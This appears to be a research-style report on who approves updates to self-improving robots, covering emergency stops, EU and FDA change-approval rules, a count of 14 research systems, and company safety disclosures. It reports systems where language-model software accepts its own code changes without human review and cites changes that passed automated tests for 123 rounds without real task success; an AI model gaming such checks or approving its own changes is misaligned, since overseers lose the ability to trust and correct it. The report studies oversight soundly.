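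Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm bolted to the floor safer, but it may make a humanoid fall on someone. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so the designer of a humanoid may need a stop that makes the robot crouch or sit before it loses power.

ISO 25785-1 is a planned safety standard for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance on legs, wheels or other supports. It was at an early draft stage in 2025. Until it is finished, manufacturers have to apply general machinery standards and explain in their own risk assessments how they deal with falls.

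Retraining can also have different legal consequences for a humanoid, because a new walking policy can affect whether the robot stays upright, which a new grasping policy rarely does for a fixed arm. If the walking policy made falls more likely and required extra measures to keep the robot stable, the update would meet the fourth condition for a substantial modification. If the manufacturer hadn't planned the update, whoever installed it could take on the manufacturer's duties.

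### Could regulators approve a range of changes in advance?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued guidance for AI software two years later. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

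A plan has three parts. For the bottle-packing arms, they might look like this:

1. **Description of modifications.** The company may retrain the person detector for new lighting and work clothing, but may not change the cameras, the arm's speed limit or the area it covers.
2. **Modification protocol.** The company collects new recordings in a specified way, then tests each candidate on cases it didn't use for training. It rejects any candidate that misses more people than the incumbent or takes longer than 0.1 seconds to react. The protocol also specifies how to install and monitor an update.
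3. **Impact assessment.** The company explains the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the tests control those risks.

The FDA authorises the plan, but each update still has to pass the tests. If an update fails, the company can't use it under the plan. Changes outside the range the plan describes may need a new application.

The strongest reason to use such plans for robots is that learned systems may need frequent updates. If a notified body examined every new detector, it could delay one that recognises people more reliably. With a plan, it could examine the test method once and let the company release improvements within agreed limits. The company would also have to choose its pass marks before seeing the results, as Waymo does with its release targets.

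EU law already partly provides for approving changes in advance, since a planned update can't be a substantial modification. But type-examination has no explicit procedure for approving a range of future detectors. Full quality assurance comes closer, because it approves a company's process. Unlike an FDA plan, though, it doesn't necessarily list the permitted changes and pass marks.

One objection is that an industrial robot's safety depends more on where people use it. A manufacturer might test its detector in a bright warehouse, while an employer installs it in a dark, steamy one. The integrator may also have changed the cameras or the layout. To cover every cell, a manufacturer's plan would have to set clear limits on the installation, require local checks, and specify who could retrain the detector.

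False promotions and small losses can also add up over many updates, as with any repeated gate, so a plan would need a limit on total risk, fresh test cases and a fixed minimum standard.

Advance approval would do little for grasping policies, because manufacturers and employers can already update them without an outside body's permission. A mandatory plan would add paperwork, and testing each policy would still take many physical trials. Companies could voluntarily use a similar plan to decide which changes their own staff may release.

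Person detectors are a better fit because they are more likely to need outside approval, and engineers can run a new version on thousands of stored recordings before it controls anything. Engineers still need to run tests in the actual cell. If a new grasping policy makes the arm hold bottles higher, for example, the arm may block the camera's view of a person the detector used to see.

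## Who makes the release decision in laboratories and robot companies, and how often is it automated?

In published research on self-improving robots, software usually decides which changes to keep. The papers give much less detail about who allows a changed robot to move. Of 14 recent systems counted, 11 ran on physical robots. People clearly chose the updates in one of those 11 and decided what could run on hardware in three. Robot companies disclose too little for outsiders to make a similar count.

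### Fourteen systems

There appears to be no official figure for how often robot developers automate acceptance or release. The count here covers systems described in papers from 2025 and 2026 that change their own policies, code, skills or stored advice. It leaves out systems such as RoboLineage, where it was unclear whether a physical robot had run the updates.

This section introduces three systems. *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to improve policies that steer a flexible endoscope. In *RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write and revise a household robot's skill programs. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a language model revises a robot skill after further successful attempts at the same task.

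The count sorts the systems into five groups:

- **Human acceptance:** people choose which changes to keep.
- **Automated, supervised:** software chooses, while people supervise the robot or decide what moves from simulation to hardware.
- **Automated, no supervision reported:** software chooses, and the count found no description of people supervising the robot.
- **No gate:** a new version enters use without first passing a comparison with the old one.
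- **Simulation only:** no physical robot ran the changes.

"Not reported" in the table means that the count found no statement of who gives permission. Someone may still have given it.

| Group | System | What changes | What decides whether to keep it | Who permits physical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human acceptance | EndoRSI | Policy, training data and settings | Investigators, after a coding agent screens candidates | Investigators and the robot's operator |
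| Automated, supervised | RoboRSI | Skill programs | A language-model "Manager" | Not reported; people supervise |
| Automated, supervised | ASPIRE | Library of advice | Tests by coding agents | Researchers chose three skills to transfer |
| Automated, supervised | RPG | Skill library and prompt | Fixed rule on success rates | Researchers froze and adapted the final version |
| Automated, no supervision reported | ENPIRE | Training and control code | Coding agents | People set limits in advance |
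| Automated, no supervision reported | ROBO-COP | Policy weights and memory | Adoption test | Not reported |
| No gate | RECAP | Policy weights | Each new policy enters use | Not reported; people can take over |
| No gate | SOP | Policy weights | Updates follow a schedule | Not reported; people can take over |
| No gate | *Learning while Deploying* | Policy weights | Updates follow a schedule | Not reported; people can take over |
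| No gate | *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Policy weights | Updates follow a schedule | Not reported |
| No gate | *Explore, Execute, Evolve* | Written skills | Each revision enters use | Not reported |
| Simulation only | AgenticRobotics | Policy weights | Statistical test | Not needed |
| Simulation only | Qin and colleagues' skill gate | Retrained skills | Test for lost reward | Not needed |
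| Simulation only | RoboDoctor | Stored lessons | Format check | Not needed |

Of the 11 systems that used hardware, software decided whether to accept a change in five, people decided in one, and the other five had no gate. So in ten of the 11, a change could be kept without a person choosing it.

People decided what could run on hardware in three of the 11 systems: EndoRSI, ASPIRE and RPG. In ENPIRE, people only set limits in advance. For the other seven, no statement of who gave permission was found.

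These results don't represent robotics as a whole. Researchers tend to publish systems that automate something new, and a team that retrains a policy by hand and picks the best version has little reason to write about that choice. Some organisations also appear more than once. NVIDIA researchers worked on both ENPIRE and ROBO-COP, and AgiBot built the fleets in *SOP* and *Learning while Deploying*.

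Even in a random sample, one system in 11 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to 41%. The result also depends on the classification of EndoRSI, because its coding agent rejected some candidates before people considered them. Moving EndoRSI to the supervised group would leave no system with human acceptance.

### Do people still choose the updates?

Zhou and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that humans still make the final choice of which update to adopt. Their claim is about robot training in general, while the count covers systems designed to improve with less human help, so the two don't necessarily contradict each other. The only source they cite for the claim dates from 2020, before language models could rewrite robot code, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

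The grading scheme would also affect any count of how often release decisions are automated. A system is graded L0 if humans select its updates, so a count limited to systems graded L1 or higher would find none with human selection.

However, an L0 grade doesn't mean that a person approves each update. RECAP relies on people to label its trials, which is also enough for an L0 grade, but it runs every new policy. The same is true of robot fleets that learn from human corrections and load new weights on a schedule.

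Zhou and colleagues also want researchers to record whether people intervened in learning or chose updates, and what part people played in authorising physical operation.

### Who has authority in a laboratory?

EndoRSI has the clearest division of authority in the count. In its main task, a motorised endoscope has to pass its tip through a 10 mm hole in a silicone model. Each round works as follows:

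1. The coding agent studies earlier trials and prepares a candidate policy. It has no connection to the camera or motors while the robot is ready to move.
2. The investigators decide whether the candidate may run. The candidate then stays fixed throughout its evaluation.
3. The operator puts the endoscope in its starting position, authorises motion and controls the emergency stop.
4. Separate software limits the size of each movement and sends a command of zero if the policy has no valid plan.
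5. The operator records a success, a failure or an emergency stop, and the agent uses the results to prepare the next candidate.

The first policy tested on the robot followed the investigators' suggestion to split the task into two steps, lining up with the hole and then advancing. The agent found support for the idea in existing recordings, and the policy behaved as intended when the agent replayed them. On the robot, however, the endoscope lunged forward. All 16 attempts ended in an emergency stop, and the median time to the first lunge was 0.15 seconds. People usually take longer than that to react to something they see, so the operator could cut a lunge short but probably not prevent it.

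The investigators approved the first policy because the evidence they had beforehand supported it, but it proved dangerous on the robot and they ended the test. They then rejected a second candidate without running it. That candidate used the same two-part design and had no learned way to stop. Their authority was therefore most useful after the first failure. The harm was limited partly because the trials used a silicone model.

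The agent then developed a different policy through four generations. The first generation succeeded in two of 21 attempts and needed five emergency stops. The fourth succeeded in 17 of 21, and none of the last three needed an emergency stop. But with only 21 attempts, a policy that never needed an emergency stop could still have a true emergency-stop rate as high as 13%. Ng and colleagues explain who could approve a generation, but their main text doesn't give a success rate required for approval.

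The fourth policy later succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts in a second group of pig windpipes, while an experienced operator and a novice each succeeded in all 21 of theirs. On this evidence, the policy was not ready to replace a human operator, even though it was much better than the earlier policies.

The operator's labels also helped to train later policies, so a careless or biased operator could have misled the agent. Independent reviewers watched recordings of 546 trials and agreed with the operator every time on whether the attempt had succeeded. They couldn't check the number of emergency stops this way because the videos didn't show whether the operator had pressed the button.

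Institutional review is harder to find. The ethics statement in *EndoRSI* covers the source of the animal tissue and the absence of patients and live animals, but it doesn't describe a safety review of each policy. University ethics boards mainly review research on people and live animals, so they may never review a robot that pushes blocks across an empty table. No institutional review of an individual update was found in any of the other ten hardware systems counted.

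The same researchers may therefore build a policy, choose its test, allow it to run and judge the result. This can be reasonable for a small arm with nobody in reach, but it is a much weaker check than Waymo's process, which divides the work among three levels of staff.

### When a language model approves the change

In RoboRSI, software makes the acceptance decision. The wheeled, one-armed robot picks up objects from the floor and puts them in the right containers. The physical experiment covered 104 runs and 24 hours of operation.

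After a failed run, a language model called the Reviewer looks for the earliest skill that didn't achieve its stated result and writes a repair for it. In one run, the robot held a wrapper over the correct bin without letting go, because the arm had reported a small positioning error. The repair made the placing skill check the arm's actual position and then complete the release, and the next placement succeeded.

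A second language model, the Manager, decides whether a repair enters the library. Wen and colleagues describe the update as

G_{t+1} = G_t ⊕ V(Δ_t; H_t)

where *G_t* is the current collection of tasks and skills, Δ_t is the proposed repair, and *H_t* contains recent successes and failures on the tasks it could affect. The validation step *V* returns the repair if it passes review and testing. Otherwise it returns an empty change, and the collection stays the same.

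In simulation, a repair must succeed from at least two specified starting arrangements. For the physical robot, the system replays records from the four most recent suitable runs and repeats its existing software tests, but nobody repeats the earlier tasks on the robot. Replaying a record can show whether new code interprets old camera images and messages correctly, but not how objects would respond to different movements. Four runs are also too few to reveal most occasional faults.

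The Manager isn't fully independent either, because it can edit a repair and then decide whether to approve it.

People still set the robot's goals, correct its mistakes, supervise its safety and restore the room before each run. On-site staff confirm each placement, and the skills can't change during a run. But Wen and colleagues don't describe anyone who must approve each new version before the next run.

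Their analysis suggests one way to decide where human review would be most useful. If a repair changes only the tasks that use a certain skill, then

|J_new − J_old| ≤ sum of p(q) over the affected tasks

*J* is the robot's average failure rate, and *p(q)* is the share of its work that consists of task *q*. If a repair affects tasks that make up 5% of the work, it can raise or lower the average failure rate by at most 5 percentage points. A repair to a grasping skill that every task uses could change it by up to 100 points. A laboratory could let software approve the first repair and have a person review the second.

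This limit assumes that the system can identify every task that depends on the skill, and that the repair doesn't change anything else those tasks share. It also measures failures but not the harm they cause. Even a rarely used skill could injure someone, so a laboratory would also need to consider the possible damage.

### What automated acceptance can mean

Software that makes the release decision may apply a demanding test or hardly any. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes several ways robot systems add skills to a library. RoboCoder keeps code after a vision-language model accepts the result. Teach and Grow requires a skill to pass a test from held-out starting states. DROC instead stores lessons from human corrections, so people provide the judgment even though software maintains the library.

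*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) describes a system that admits a skill to its library before there is much evidence that the skill works. Software checks that the code can be called, uses only available functions and doesn't duplicate an existing skill. The skill is then labeled "experimental", and its reliability rating can improve only through later use. The label means that other parts of the system should use the skill with care, but its first real test may come during a task.

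*AdaRSI* (2026) applies a test earlier, to training data. An agent collects a set of examples and trains a temporary copy of the policy on them. If the copy does better than the original, the agent accepts the examples for the final round of training. Any measured improvement is enough, so a lucky test result could lead the agent to accept examples that don't help.

Changes can pass automated tests without adding up to success on the target task. *Towards Agentic Robots* cites a study in which this happened over 123 rounds, even though the software replayed old cases, compared versions on matched cases and used held-out tests.

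The people who write the release rule also have to choose what the software measures. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, one update raised success on six difficult real-world tasks from 88.3% to 93.3%, but the average time for a successful attempt rose from 23.1 to 26.2 minutes. As with RECAP's box assembly, whether the update passed an automated check would depend on whether the check included speed.

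### Supervising robots without approving updates

A person can supervise a robot closely without having any say over its next update. In Google DeepMind's AutoRT, an early supervised fleet that Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues described in 2024, language models proposed tasks for more than 20 robots in several buildings. One person could supervise three to five robots at once, and the project collected 77,000 trials.

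The AutoRT supervisors' job was to keep the robots' activity safe. Xiao and colleagues point out that AutoRT collected data for later use and did not improve a policy within the same loop. The supervisors therefore had no stream of new versions to approve.

On the AgiBot fleets used in *SOP* and in the similar system from Wang and colleagues, people could take over from a failing robot, but the robots still received new weights on a frequent schedule. If the bottle-packing arms worked this way, a supervisor could save a slipping bottle but could not reject the next policy.

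ENPIRE reduced supervision further. Xiao and colleagues write that its robot stations ran unattended, but in their acknowledgements they thank five people for "fleet operation" without explaining what that work involved. These people may have repaired equipment or watched the robots without taking part in any decision about the policies.

People also helped with the physical trials in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, because ROBO-COP couldn't reset the objects itself. Someone was therefore close to the arm between trials. The paper doesn't say whether that person could refuse to run a candidate. These two cases are a reason for caution about the "no supervision reported" group, since researchers may leave routine human work out of a paper.

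### What robot companies disclose

Companies that sell or operate robots have stronger reasons than laboratories to control releases, because their robots work around customers and employees. These companies publish mostly about what their robots can do, and rarely explain who approves a retrained policy.

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, still relies on people to assess performance in Rehearsal, a project from October 2026. If those assessments determine which changes are kept, people make at least part of the acceptance decision. It would still be unclear who allows a changed robot to leave the laboratory.

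When Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it said it was working with its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review body. A standing council gives employees outside the robotics team a chance to raise concerns. The company didn't say in the announcement whether the council votes on each new policy, or what result a policy needs to pass.

Physical Intelligence has published an unusually detailed account of RECAP, but we found no statement of who approved each new policy before it ran in the factory.

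Agility and Amazon both have robots in working warehouses, but neither appears to publish a pass mark for retrained policies or say who approves them. They may still have release gates that they don't disclose. Companies have little legal obligation to describe their procedures publicly, and competitors could learn from a detailed release rule how well a robot works.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a US federal court in California in November 2025. In the complaint, which CNBC reported on, he alleges that Figure dismissed him that September, shortly after he had raised serious safety concerns.

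According to the complaint, Gruendel had warned executives that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance. It called his claims falsehoods and said it would discredit them in court.

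The dispute concerns robot safety in general, so it doesn't show how Figure approves a retrained policy. If Gruendel's account is accurate, the company's head of safety could warn executives but not make them act. Cruise's staff were in a similar position after the San Francisco crash.
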